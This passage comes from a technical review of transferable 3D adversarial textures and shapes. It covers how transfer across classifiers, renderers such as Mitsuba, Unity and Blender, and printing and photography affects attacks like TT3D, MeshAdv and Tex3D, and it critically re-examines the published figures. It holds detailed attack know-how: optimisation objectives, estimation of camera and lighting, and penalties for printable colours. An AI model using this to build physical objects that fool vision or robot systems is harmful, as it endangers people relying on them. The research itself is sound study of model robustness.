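| What the attack optimised | On ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Mean on the others | On DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Mean on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
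| Vertex colours and positions (baseline) | 99.90% | 3.3% (0.84–8.73) | 99.12% | 2.2% (1.10–3.91) |
| Colour network only | 56.90% | 33.0% (22.92–56.15) | 58.04% | 19.4% (13.96–24.58) |
| Feature grid only | 80.89% | 52.9% (37.29–80.59) | 89.62% | 31.9% (21.39–45.41) |
| Grid and network, no vertex shifts | 91.60% | 61.1% (49.51–78.52) | 94.28% | 44.7% (35.58–65.71) |
| Grid, network and vertex shifts (TT3D) | 88.98% | 65.4% (51.54–89.14) | 96.74% | 51.1% (36.49–70.98) |

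The baseline clearly overfits to its surrogate, succeeding almost every time on that classifier and almost never on others. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, its highest success rate on another classifier is 8.73%, on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family. TT3D's success rate is about 11 percentage points lower than the baseline's on ResNet-101 and about 62 points higher on the other classifiers. The transformers are not unusually resistant to TT3D, which succeeds 69.80% of the time on Swin-B and 55.84% on ViT-B/16.

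Transfer also depends on which network is the surrogate and which is the target. Textures made against ResNet-101 succeeded on DenseNet-121 in 89.14% of images, slightly more often than on ResNet-101, but textures made against DenseNet-121 succeeded on ResNet-101 in only 51.61%. Similarity between the two networks can't explain this difference, so one surrogate may be a better choice than another.

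Moving the vertices raises the mean rate on other classifiers slightly, by about 4 points for objects made against ResNet-101 and 6 for those made against DenseNet-121. More than a third of the ResNet-101 gain comes from tests on DenseNet-121, where the rate rises from 72.96% to 89.14%. Changing only the shape, within limits that kept the object natural, hardly ever produced an arbitrary target label, so the texture is responsible for nearly all of the transfer.

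These are digital tests under fairly easy conditions. The optimisation used a white background, and all eleven models are ImageNet classifiers with the same set of labels. With only a hundred objects, differences of one or two points are weak evidence. Huang and colleagues also tested other renderers, printed objects and other vision tasks, which later sections cover.

### Are the changes simply larger?

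Huang and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the colours of the baseline they compared with TT3D, so TT3D's better transfer cannot be explained by it changing the object more. They based the baseline on *MeshAdv* but extended it to alter colours and shape together. Its results are therefore not those of the original attack by Xiao and colleagues, which had a smoothness penalty and changed the colours only slightly.

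The supplement to the TT3D paper reports how much each attack changed the images as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller change. For brightness between 0 and 1, a PSNR of $d$ corresponds to a root-mean-square change of $10^{-d/20}$. The table below adds this conversion, which is approximate because the published values are averages. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and is meant to follow human perception more closely than PSNR does. The success rates are for textures made against ResNet-101.

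| Attack | PSNR | Change per pixel | LPIPS | Success on other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.79 | 0.204 | 0.1912 | 0.84% to 8.73% |
| TT3D, $\beta = 100$ | 22.54 | 0.075 | 0.1447 | mostly above 80% |
| TT3D, $\beta = 1000$ | 27.96 | 0.040 | 0.1153 | 51.54% to 89.14% |
| TT3D, $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 33.26 | 0.022 | 0.0874 | above 30% |

The baseline changed the images about five times as much as TT3D did at its usual setting. TT3D transferred much better even with the strictest penalty, where its changes were about nine times smaller than the baseline's. Larger changes help within TT3D, since success falls as the penalty weight $\beta$ rises, but they can't explain the gap between the two methods.

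It is less certain how natural the results look to people, because the paper includes no test like the recognition study for *MeshAdv*. Huang and colleagues describe their textures as semantically meaningful, whereas the baseline's look like noise. In one of their examples, the attack turns "bread" into "stove". If such a texture begins to show parts of a stove, it is less surprising that many classifiers output "stove", and a person might hesitate too, which none of the three image measures would detect.

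### Parameters or smoothness?

Huang and colleagues attribute the transfer to changing the object at two levels, a "foundational feature level" in the grid and "decision-making" layers in the network. The term "decision-making" is misleading because the colour network only turns features into colours. The victim classifier assigns the label, and it receives only the rendered image.

A more concrete explanation is that vertices share parameters. If $h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vertex colours, a direct attack with step size $\eta$ changes the colours by $-\eta h$. In TT3D, the step first goes to the parameters, and the colours then change by approximately

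$$-\eta\, J J^{\top} h,$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every colour with respect to every parameter. The matrix $J J^{\top}$ mixes the gradients of vertices whose colours depend on the same parameters.

Sharing parameters among vertices favours transfer if the part of the gradient common to all the vertices reflects a broad pattern that other classifiers also recognise, and the random part reflects peculiarities of the surrogate. For example, 100 vertices might depend equally on one parameter, each with a gradient made up of a common part of 0.1 and a random part of +1 or −1. At a single vertex, the random part is ten times as large as the common part. Over all 100 vertices, the common parts add up to 10, while the random parts mostly cancel and typically leave about 10 in either direction.

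The ablations fit this account better than a simple explanation based on the number of parameters. Optimising both the grid and the network gives the attack more parameters than optimising either alone, but the textures transfer better. For textures made against ResNet-101, the mean success rate on other classifiers is 58% of the rate on ResNet-101 when only the network is optimised, 65% when only the grid is optimised, and 73% when both are. Grids of this type can also hold more values than a mesh has vertex colours.

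Attacks on point clouds offer a parallel. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) confines changes to a shared low-rank subspace, so a few common patterns determine how all the points move. It reports better transfer across architectures and datasets than earlier attacks.

But sharing parameters probably also makes the texture smoother, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to attack vertex colours directly, with a smoothness penalty strong enough to remove the noise. If that attack transferred as well as TT3D, the NeRF would be just one way to smooth a texture. If it still transferred poorly, the structure of the grid and the network would matter in itself. A fair baseline should also include a loss that keeps its gradient after the surrogate outputs the target, since *Two Heads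 Are Better Than One* found that this choice has a large effect.

### Optimising against several classifiers

The attacker can also keep the direct method and change the surrogate. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, used an ensemble of six classifiers and minimised their average loss,

$$\frac{1}{6} \sum_{j=1}^{6} L\big(g_j(I),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, TV(I),$$

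where $I$ is a render of the object and $TV$ is total variation, here the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. This does for classifiers what EOT does for viewpoints. If each classifier's gradient has a common part and an independent part of its own, averaging six of them keeps the common part and shrinks the independent part to about $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 41%. The benefit is smaller when the classifiers have similar peculiarities.

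Two of the six models, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, were trained normally. The other four were ResNets trained adversarially, on images that already contain an attack. Faint noise affects these robust models less, so an attack on them tends to produce recognisable features of the target, such as parts of an ostrich on a tank. Pestana and colleagues report that adding robust models made the textures more realistic and more transferable. They chose the combination by trial and error and illustrate the difference with an example, but their tables don't compare ensembles.

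The main test used six textures for a 3D tank, with banana, chameleon, gorilla, ostrich, strawberry and tree frog as the target classes. Eight views and 21 backgrounds gave 168 images per texture. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, the average share of images labelled "tank" fell from 73.4% with the original texture to between 0.1% and 8.7%, depending on the target.

This is strong transfer, but the figures are not comparable with TT3D's success rates. An image counts here if the classifier gives it any label except "tank", even though the attack aimed at a particular target. The baseline in the TT3D experiments might also have looked effective by this measure, since it changed the images so heavily. Some of the classifiers recognised the tank poorly even without the attack. VGG-16, for example, labelled it correctly in only 29.8% of the original images. Three of the 18 classifiers (DenseNet-121,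 Inception-v3 and ResNet-50) share architectures with members of the ensemble.

Pestana and colleagues probably also greatly overstate the benefit of including backgrounds in the optimisation. They report an average accuracy on "tank" of 1.91% with backgrounds and 13.03% without, but the higher figure closely matches an average that includes the unaltered tank alongside the six altered ones. The six alone average about 3.1%.

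Even so, the experiment is relevant to the dispute over parameters and smoothness because it shows that a texture optimised directly can still affect many other classifiers. Its usual smoothness weight was small, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, so the ensemble may explain most of the transfer. In a separate example, a submarine with whales as its targets, a weight of 0.01 blurred the textures but left them mostly effective on other classifiers. The effects of the ensemble and the smoothness penalty can't be separated without a test that uses one ordinary surrogate and the same penalty.

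Pestana and colleagues also tested a much simpler texture, a photograph of a banana wrapped around the tank. In the four examples shown, this fooled only ResNet50v2, in one image, and most of the top labels were still "tank". A large, visible picture of the target object is therefore not enough by itself.

Later attacks choose their ensembles more systematically. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), which works on flat images, modifies its surrogate transformers to make them more diverse and reports better transfer. For detectors, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* selects surrogates using a cosine measure. An ensemble could be combined with TT3D's indirect colours, but no experiment seems to have tried this.

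### Newer classifiers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a mesh texture made against one classifier fools current classifiers. The models in the TT3D experiments date from 2014 to 2021, and the 18 models that Pestana and colleagues tested are all convolutional networks.

The closest studies use a different kind of object or test a different task. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (2024) altered the images used to build a Gaussian splat. The resulting object sharply lowered the confidence of CLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained to match images with captions, though the effect was weaker from some new camera positions. The attack was also computed using CLIP, so the result shows that a newer type of classifier is vulnerable but does not measure transfer. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) and *CAM3D* (2025) test object detectors, and *Tex3D* tests robot control models. *Devling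 into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews and benchmarks transfer between image classifiers, but a mesh texture also has to keep working when the viewpoint changes.

TT3D's result of 55.84% on ViT-B/16 is a poor predictor of how well its textures would work on a model like CLIP. CLIP can use the same architecture, but it was trained on images with captions rather than ImageNet labels, which could change the patterns it responds to.

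## Why does the effect weaken in a different renderer?

A texture can overfit its surrogate renderer as well as its surrogate classifier. In the formula $I = R(M; P, L)$, replacing $R$ changes the image even if the object, camera and lights stay the same. Attackers often have to switch renderers because game engines and photorealistic renderers usually provide no gradients. They optimise the texture in a simpler, differentiable renderer and then move the object to the target renderer.

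Testing in a second renderer also helps answer Xiao and colleagues' objection to custom renderers. If an altered object still misleads the classifier there, quirks of the original renderer can't fully explain the effect.

### What another renderer does to a pattern

Suppose two neighbouring texels have a brightness of 0.4 and 0.6. Simple matt shading multiplies both by the light that reaches the surface, here 0.65 (0.30 from ambient light and 0.35 from a lamp). The table shows how the two texels would look after other common rendering steps.

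| Rendering step | Darker texel | Lighter texel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt shading only | 0.260 | 0.390 | 0.130 |
| A shadow blocks the lamp | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| A highlight adds 0.7 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.040 |
| Gamma correction | 0.329 | 0.493 | 0.164 |
| Gamma correction and tone mapping | 0.317 | 0.452 | 0.135 |
| Filtering averages the two texels | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.000 |

The differentiable renderer in *MeshAdv* draws no shadows. In a renderer that does, a shadow can more than halve the contrast of a pattern, and it adds an edge. Interreflection also changes colours. For example, a red tablecloth reflects reddish light onto the lower part of an object, so a single colour correction for the whole object would not undo the change.

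Renderers also differ in how they represent materials. Meloni and colleagues explain that the standard material in the game engine Unity3D has separate settings for base colour, metallic look, smoothness and other properties, while simpler renderers put most of this information into one colour image. A smooth material produces highlights, which leave the difference between two texels unchanged as long as both values stay below 1. The renderer reduces any higher value to 1, so part or all of the pattern can disappear.

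Gamma correction is needed because image files store light nonlinearly, roughly as the physical brightness raised to the power 1/2.2. Many renderers decode the texture, calculate the light and encode the result again, whereas a simple one may multiply the stored values by the lighting without decoding them. Tone mapping compresses a wide range of light into the range a screen can show. The table uses the curve $L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the light before compression. It reduces contrast most in bright areas.

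All these steps except filtering keep the lighter texel lighter. In the linear formula, a small texture change $\delta$ shifts the target's score by about $h \cdot A\delta$. If a new renderer multiplied every weight in $A$ by 0.5, the shift would halve but keep its sign. In practice, the light changes unevenly across the object, and the gradient $h$ also changes because the classifier receives a different image.

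Filtering can do more damage to a fine pattern because it changes which texels contribute to each pixel. Many engines use mipmaps, a series of smaller copies of the texture, each made by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 texels in the previous one. A pattern that alternates from texel to texel disappears once the object is far enough away for the engine to use the half-size copy. Anti-aliasing has a similar effect, because a ray tracer typically averages the colours at many points within a pixel, while a simple renderer may use only the colour at the centre.

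Even the mean colour that a fine pattern fades to depends on the renderer. Equal numbers of black and white texels give 0.5 if the renderer averages the stored values, but about 0.73 if it averages the light before encoding it. A small shift can also undo an attack. In Athalye's cat example, about 0.3 of a pixel was enough, and two renderers that place their pixel centres half a pixel apart differ by more than that.

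Converting the files adds further changes:

- If a program reads a gamma-encoded texture as linear, every colour is wrong.
- Baking vertex colours into a UV image resamples them and can blend unrelated colours along the seams.
- Game engines often compress textures. The common format BC1 gives each block of 4 × 4 texels only four colours, all on a line between two chosen ones, so sixteen independently altered texels can't all keep their values.

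### Altered shapes in Mitsuba

Xiao and colleagues took shapes they had altered using the Neural Mesh Renderer and rendered them in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, with the same camera, lighting parameters and classifiers. On average, DenseNet mislabelled 59.8% of the new images and Inception-v3 mislabelled 60.9%. The results varied greatly with the attack's target label. Inception-v3 made an error in 83.3% of cases when the target was a bicycle, but in only 32.1% when it was a chair.

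Targeted attacks barely transferred to a different renderer, although the same shapes had almost always received their target label in the original one. This may be because the attack optimised each shape for a single view, and because a targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier outputs the chosen label, not just any wrong one.

The 60% may overstate the transfer, because Xiao and colleagues checked that the classifiers recognised the unaltered objects in the Neural Mesh Renderer but report no such check for Mitsuba.

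The test also covered only shape, which affects the image mainly through shading, and shading is what changes between these two renderers. Light bouncing between surfaces can brighten the dark side of a dent. A painted pattern stays on the surface under any lighting, so a texture might transfer better than a shape, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Estimating an unknown camera and light

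An attacker may not know the camera and lighting settings of the other renderer. For this case, Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the unaltered mesh $M$, a photorealistic image $I'$ of it in the scene, a mask $m$ that marks the object's pixels in that image, and the classifier. The attack then has four steps:

1. Find the camera $\hat{P}$ whose silhouette of the object best matches the mask, by minimising $\lVert R_{\text{mask}}(M; P) - m \rVert^2$. Lighting doesn't affect a silhouette, so the attacker can ignore it here.
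2. Keep $\hat{P}$ fixed and find the lighting $\hat{L}$ that best reproduces the object's colours, by minimising $\lVert m \odot (R(M; \hat{P}, L) - I') \rVert^2$. The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the background doesn't count.
3. Compute the adversarial mesh with $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{L}$, adding small random changes to both.
4. Put the mesh back in the original scene, render it with the photorealistic renderer and run the classifier on the result.

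They approximated the lighting with five directional lamps and one ambient light. The fit can't be exact, because bounced light and obstructions make the real lighting vary from place to place, while the Neural Mesh Renderer uses the same lamps everywhere. The random changes in step 3 are meant to cover such errors.

In one outdoor scene, the method made a classifier label a Mitsuba image of an aeroplane "hammerhead". In an indoor scene, an altered model of a rabbit made a detector miss a chair. These examples show that a targeted attack can still work in a different renderer if the attacker first matches the settings. But they are single demonstrations without a success rate, and the procedure works for one fixed camera. The attacker also needs the classifier's gradients, so only the renderer is a black box.

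### Textures in a game engine

Meloni and colleagues computed adversarial textures in PyTorch3D, then tested them on objects in SAILenv, a virtual environment built on Unity3D. PyTorch3D used simple matt shading, while Unity used physically based materials. The researchers treated Unity's base-colour image as if it were PyTorch3D's colour texture, and say this approximation works best in neutral light and for materials that reflect little. A Blender script converted every object from Unity's format (FBX) to PyTorch3D's (OBJ), and a Unity plugin converted the result back.

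Unity provides no gradients, but it does produce images, and the attack uses them to choose which texels to alter. For each view, it goes through these steps:

1. Render the unaltered object in Unity and run the classifier on the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. This requires gradients from the classifier but not from Unity.
3. Rescale the absolute values to between 0 and 1, and mark every pixel above a threshold (0.05 or 0.2 in the experiments).
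4. Render the object in PyTorch3D and pass gradients back to the texture only through the marked pixels.

A texel that appears only in unmarked pixels keeps its original colour. The main purpose of this selection is to make the alteration smaller and probably harder for people to notice. It doesn't correct for how Unity will draw the new colours. Attacks without the selection usually reduced accuracy most but altered much more of the texture. The stricter threshold tended to give the smallest changes and the weakest effect.

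Meloni and colleagues used ten objects and 60 views of each. They report the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}},$$

so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a drop of 50%. The measure takes the object's original accuracy into account, which the Mitsuba test doesn't do. The limit in the table is the largest change allowed in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

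| Limit | MobileNetV2: PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2: Unity | Inception-v3: PyTorch3D | Inception-v3: Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 59% | 89% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 63% | 93% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 64% | 99% | 38% |

The textures lost much of their effect in Unity, especially against Inception-v3. Raising the limit on texture changes from 0.10 to 0.50 added at most one point. This may be because the attack changes values by only 0.01 per step, so few texels came near the higher limit. The additional changes may also have fitted PyTorch3D's shading and not carried over to Unity.

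The attack's effect varied widely among the ten objects, which the averages don't show. In Unity, one object lost all of its correct Inception-v3 labels at every limit, while another became slightly easier to recognise after the attack. The effect also depended on the classifier. For the tennis racket at the highest limit, MobileNetV2's accuracy dropped by 100% in PyTorch3D and 94% in Unity, while Inception-v3's dropped by 97% and 7%. The MobileNetV2 averages cover only nine objects in PyTorch3D and eight in Unity, because the classifier didn't recognise the others even before the attack.

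### TT3D in MeshLab and Blender

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* reports the largest of these comparisons for targeted textures. Huang and colleagues optimised their TT3D objects with Nvdiffrast, then rendered them in MeshLab, a mesh-processing program, and in Blender. The table shows the share of images that the surrogate classifier assigned the target label, and the mean share for the ten other classifiers.

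| Renderer | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Mean on ten others | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Mean on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvdiffrast | 88.98% | 65.4% | 96.74% | 51.1% |
| MeshLab | 60.74% | 48.7% | 74.67% | 39.2% |
| Blender | 83.88% | 47.9% | 88.75% | 35.3% |

The success rates that Huang and colleagues report are almost all lower in other renderers than in Nvdiffrast, which doesn't support their conclusion that there is "no significant performance degradation". On classifiers other than the surrogate, the mean rate fell by 12 to 17 percentage points, or 23% to 31% of the rate in Nvdiffrast. The rate was lower in 43 of the 44 comparisons with Nvdiffrast, which cover both sets of objects, all eleven classifiers and both new renderers. The exception is EfficientNet-B0 in MeshLab, where objects made against DenseNet-121 did slightly better (43.04% instead of 40.59%).

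TT3D's broader claim that its objects still work in unfamiliar renderers is well supported. A 48% success rate for randomly chosen target labels on unfamiliar classifiers is strong, and far better than the targeted result for *MeshAdv* in Mitsuba. However, TT3D altered mainly texture instead of shape and optimised for many viewpoints, so comparing the two experiments can't show which difference explains the better result.

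Rendering in Blender lowered the rate on the surrogate by 5 points for ResNet-101 and 8 for DenseNet-121, but lowered it on the other classifiers by about 17 and 16 points on average. This is probably because the target label usually scores far above the other labels on the surrogate but only slightly above them elsewhere, so the same disturbance changes more labels on the other classifiers. MeshLab doesn't fit this explanation as well, because it lowered the rate on the surrogates by more than the mean rate on the other classifiers. Its images probably differ from Nvdiffrast's in some other way.

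It is unclear how many images the Blender figures are based on. All eleven rates for the DenseNet-121 objects match whole multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests a test on 640 images instead of the main experiment's 10,000. If the Blender test used only some of the objects, that selection could account for part of the decline, but it wouldn't explain why a similar decline appears in MeshLab on the other classifiers.

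Differences in lighting, shading and colour handling seem the more likely cause here. Fine-pattern filtering is probably not the main cause, because TT3D's vertex colours blend smoothly across each triangle. Testing this would require changing one rendering step at a time.

### Randomised settings

The simplest remedy is to treat the renderer's settings as another source of variation in EOT. The attacker can vary the lighting, contrast, blur and noise at every optimisation step, so that the texture's effect doesn't depend on a single look.

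Randomisation covers only what the attacker's renderer can draw. If the renderer doesn't draw shadows, the attacker can darken the whole object but can't optimise the texture for a shadow that falls across part of it. Darkening random parts of the finished image would imitate some shadows, but they wouldn't depend on the object's shape as real ones do. Covering a wider range of conditions also tends to require a larger change to the texture, as does covering a wider range of viewpoints.

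The *R-PGA* attack (2026) represents the scene with 3D Gaussian splats whose lighting can be changed. The paper attributes the weakness of earlier camouflage partly to simulations that omit or oversimplify lighting. It also argues that EOT's average can hide lighting conditions where the attack fails badly, just as it can hide bad viewpoints. Averaging over more lamps doesn't remove this problem.

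Changing the light can weaken an attack even if the renderer stays the same. *Beyond the Patch* describes textures that draw a robot's gripper towards the wrong object. In simulation, they succeeded 79.08% of the time in normal light, 77.04% in bright light and 67.80% in dim light. Comparing two renderers with different lighting would therefore mix the effects of lighting and rendering method.

Attackers can also rely less on fine detail. *Beyond the Patch* reports a mean success rate of 80.36% when the optimisation starts with distant views, which favour coarse patterns, and then moves closer. The rate was 73.72% when distances were mixed and 67.04% when close views came first. These tests concern distance, but filtering in another renderer removes much the same fine detail as distance does, so a coarse pattern should also work better there.

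### Hybrid images

Robot simulators pose a particular problem for attackers, because they calculate the physics and draw the scene but usually give no gradients for surface colours. Rebuilding the entire scene in a differentiable renderer takes work and slows down the attack. *Tex3D* and *Beyond the Patch* instead let the simulator draw the scene and a differentiable renderer draw only the altered object. They combine the two images with a mask:

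$$I = m \odot I_{\text{diff}}(T) + (1 - m) \odot I_{\text{sim}}.$$

Here $m$ is 1 at the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, $I_{\text{diff}}$ is the differentiable render with texture $T$, and $I_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's image. The robot's control model receives the complete scene, but the gradient reaches the texture only through the object's pixels:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial T} = m \odot \frac{\partial I_{\text{diff}}}{\partial T}.$$

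Where the gripper covers part of the object, the mask should be 0 so that the hidden texels receive no gradient. *Tex3D* takes its mask from the MuJoCo simulator, which has the positions of all the objects.

For the two images to fit together, the object must appear in the same place and under the same light in both. At every moment, *Tex3D* copies the object's pose and the camera settings from MuJoCo to Nvdiffrast. It then places each vertex $\tilde{v}$ in the image with

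$$v^{\text{clip}} = K_t\, E_t\, W_t\, \tilde{v},$$

where $W_t$ moves the vertex from the object's own coordinates into the scene, $E_t$ converts the result to coordinates relative to the camera, and $K_t$ applies the perspective. All three are 4 × 4 matrices. For the lighting, it copies the strength of the ambient light, the strength of the diffuse light and the reflectance of the object's material.

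Removing either the geometric or the lighting alignment weakened the attack in tests on the robot control model OpenVLA. The full method made 88.1% of simulated tasks fail, compared with 65.8% without geometric alignment, 76.8% without lighting alignment and 24.1% with no attack. The larger drop from wrong geometry fits the linear formula, since a misplaced object changes which texels each pixel shows, whereas wrong lighting mostly changes their brightness. But the difference also depends on how large the two errors were.

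Drawing the whole scene in Nvdiffrast took about 24.8 seconds per step, compared with 7.2 seconds for the hybrid, and gave a failure rate of 84.6%. The hybrid's failure rate was slightly higher, probably because its background is the one the robot sees in the simulator.

*Tex3D* also tests whether the combined image itself confuses the robot. With unaltered objects, OpenVLA's failure rate was 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points higher on combined images than on MuJoCo's own across four groups of tasks. This is good evidence that mismatched rendering doesn't cause the high failure rates. *Tex3D* also reports that the two kinds of image have a structural similarity close to 1, the maximum. That is weaker evidence if the comparison covers the whole image, because both versions share the same background.

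*Beyond the Patch* uses the hybrid only to optimise the texture and runs all its simulated tests in the SAPIEN simulator's standard renderer. Its 80.36% result therefore already includes any loss from changing renderers, but the size of that loss is unknown because there is no matching figure for the hybrid images.

In a hybrid image, the simulator draws the background separately, so coloured light that the new texture would reflect onto the table may be missing or wrong. A mask of zeros and ones also gives the object a hard edge, while an anti-aliased render would blend it with the background. Most importantly, the differentiable renderer still draws the altered surface. Three lighting values may be enough to match a simple simulator such as MuJoCo, but they can't reproduce the highlights and bounced light of Mitsuba or a modern game engine.

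*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) applies the same idea within a single object, using a differentiable renderer for the parts of a vehicle that carry the adversarial texture and a physically based renderer for the rest. The detector receives a more realistic image of the vehicle as a whole, but the adversarial pattern still has the differentiable renderer's simpler shading. Other attacks on cars replace hand-written shading with a network trained to imitate the more realistic renderer.

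*UNDREAM* (2025) converts objects and textures from Unreal Engine, which many driving and drone simulators use, into a fully differentiable system. The attacker can then optimise the texture inside the simulated environment instead of pasting it into finished images. This should remove much of the mismatch with that simulator, but the texture may still overfit Unreal Engine's look and weaken in another renderer.

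Recent research has put more effort into avoiding the mismatch than into measuring it, perhaps partly for practical reasons. *ALLUDE* (2026), an evaluation system for such attacks, points out that each method ties its texture to its own renderer and UV mapping, so researchers have to adapt the parts by hand before testing the texture elsewhere.

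## Do adversarial objects still work when printed and photographed?

Printing changes an adversarial texture, and the camera changes the image again before it reaches the classifier. Attackers have no gradients for either step, so they usually approximate both during optimisation, then print the object and photograph it.

### What the printer changes

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can hold, so a very saturated green may come out duller. Colours within the printer's range, called its gamut, also come out wrong. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and measured an average error of 22.9 per pixel after printing and scanning, with a standard deviation of 38.22. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that average is 9% of the full range. Their digital attacks on whole faces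 changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average, about a thirteenth of the printing error.

These figures are for ink on paper, but colour 3D printing has the same problem. Athalye and colleagues compared a 3D-printed model with a laser printout of its texture and found large colour errors in the model. The errors also varied from one print to the next.

Many full-colour 3D printers use translucent resins. Light enters the surface at one point, scatters inside the material and leaves at another, which blurs fine details and makes neighbouring colours bleed into each other (Elek, Sumin and colleagues, 2017, *Scattering-aware Texture Reproduction for 3D Printing*). In the resins used in that paper, light travels about 0.1 mm between collisions, and some of it visibly scatters as far as 10 mm into the object. A thicker coloured layer makes colours more saturated but increases bleeding and reduces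 sharpness.

For an adversarial texture, the blur probably matters more than the printer's resolution. If a 10 cm object fills Inception-v3's 299-pixel input, each pixel covers about 0.33 mm. The printer that Elek and colleagues used has cells 0.085 mm wide, so about four fit across a pixel. But a blur 1 mm wide would spread each texel's colour over about three pixels and weaken any pattern finer than that.

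Elek and colleagues reduced the blur by simulating the scattered light and rearranging the resins beneath the surface. An attacker could use this method to keep finer patterns, but it took about an hour on a cluster of 100 processors for a slab 4.2 cm wide. Elek and colleagues tested it only on flat slabs, which they had to sand and lacquer because residue from printing distorted the colours. Lacquer makes an object glossier, so highlights may hide part of its pattern.

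The shape must also be printable. Hull and colleagues note that the mesh must be watertight (its surface has no holes) and that printing a texture for a large surface is expensive. Some attackers therefore cover only a small area with a sticker.

### What the camera and the surroundings add

A camera adjusts its exposure to the scene, which brightens or darkens the whole image. Its white balance scales the red, green and blue channels separately to compensate for the colour of the light. The sensor adds noise, and the camera's software may then sharpen and compress the picture. *Ti-Patch* (2024), which describes printed patterns designed to mislead automatic measures of video quality, warns that compression can weaken these patterns.

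The background of a real photograph also differs from those used in optimisation. The turtle's optimisation used plain backgrounds of random colours, and TT3D's used white. A real photograph may include a table edge or another object. The classifier assigns one label to the whole image, so an unrelated object can determine that label even if the texture still raises the target's score.

### Physical conditions in EOT

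For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues kept the poses and backgrounds from their simulations and added random changes to the rendered image. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Random change | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, added | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | 0.7 | 1.3 |
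| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.0 | 0.1 |

One way to combine these changes for pixel $i$ and colour channel $c$ is

$$I'_{ic} = u\,u_c\,I_{ic} + v + v_c + n_{ic},$$

where $u$ and $v$ change the brightness of the whole image, $u_c$ and $v_c$ change one channel, and $n_{ic}$ is noise. The channel terms stand in for printing errors, but they also imitate coloured light and wrong white balance.

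The ranges are wide, so the texture has to work at very different contrasts, and sometimes with part of its pattern missing. For example, two texels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.2. The lowest multipliers shrink this difference to 0.07. The highest raise the values to 1.04 and 1.56, and both become 1 if the image is limited to valid colours.

The model also applies the same colour error to the whole image, whereas a real printer may reproduce reds well and greens badly. It has no term for the blur inside the resin or for a highlight that covers one side of the object. TT3D's version of EOT does include blur and changes of contrast.

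### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Sharif and colleagues tried to avoid printing errors in advance. They first printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space and photographed it. This gave more than 10,000 printable colours, which they reduced to a set $P$ of 30. The non-printability score of a colour $\hat{p}$ is the product of its distances from all 30,

$$\text{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|,$$

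and the score of a texture is the sum over its pixels. The score is zero if every pixel has a colour from the set.

A product of 30 distances is hard to interpret for colours outside the set. Take two colours that are both 0.1 from their nearest printable colour. If the first is 0.6 from each of the other 29 and the second is 0.8 from each, the second scores about 4,200 times as high, although the printer can match both equally well. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) uses only the nearest printable colour,

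$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{\hat{p}} \min_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|,$$

which gives both colours a penalty of 0.1.

The second penalty is total variation, the sum of colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Many attacks use it to make a texture look natural. Sharif and colleagues also used it because a camera is unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. Suppose a row of texels alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Each step adds 0.2 to the penalty, and a slight blur turns the whole row into 0.5. Stripes four texels wide have the same contrast but a quarter as many steps, so their penalty is a quarter as large, and they remain visible under more blur.

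The complete objective adds both penalties to the attack loss, summed over a set of photographs $X$ of the wearer:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} L(x + r) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, \text{NPS}(r).$$

Here $r$ is the pattern on the frames, and the weights were $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$. Sharif and colleagues also used the palette to correct the colours before printing. For instance, if a requested red of 0.7 prints as 0.6, the file should contain 0.7 wherever the pattern needs 0.6. Athalye and colleagues argue that a fixed correction doesn't suit a 3D printer whose errors vary between prints, and that a texture that tolerates colour errors is safer.

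*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated random colour errors on flat adversarial patches, some with a restricted brightness range to make them less conspicuous. The attack success rates in the table suggest when colour errors matter most.

| Colour error | Unrestricted patch | Brightness range 0.35 | Brightness range 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
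| 10% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| 15% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 27.3% |

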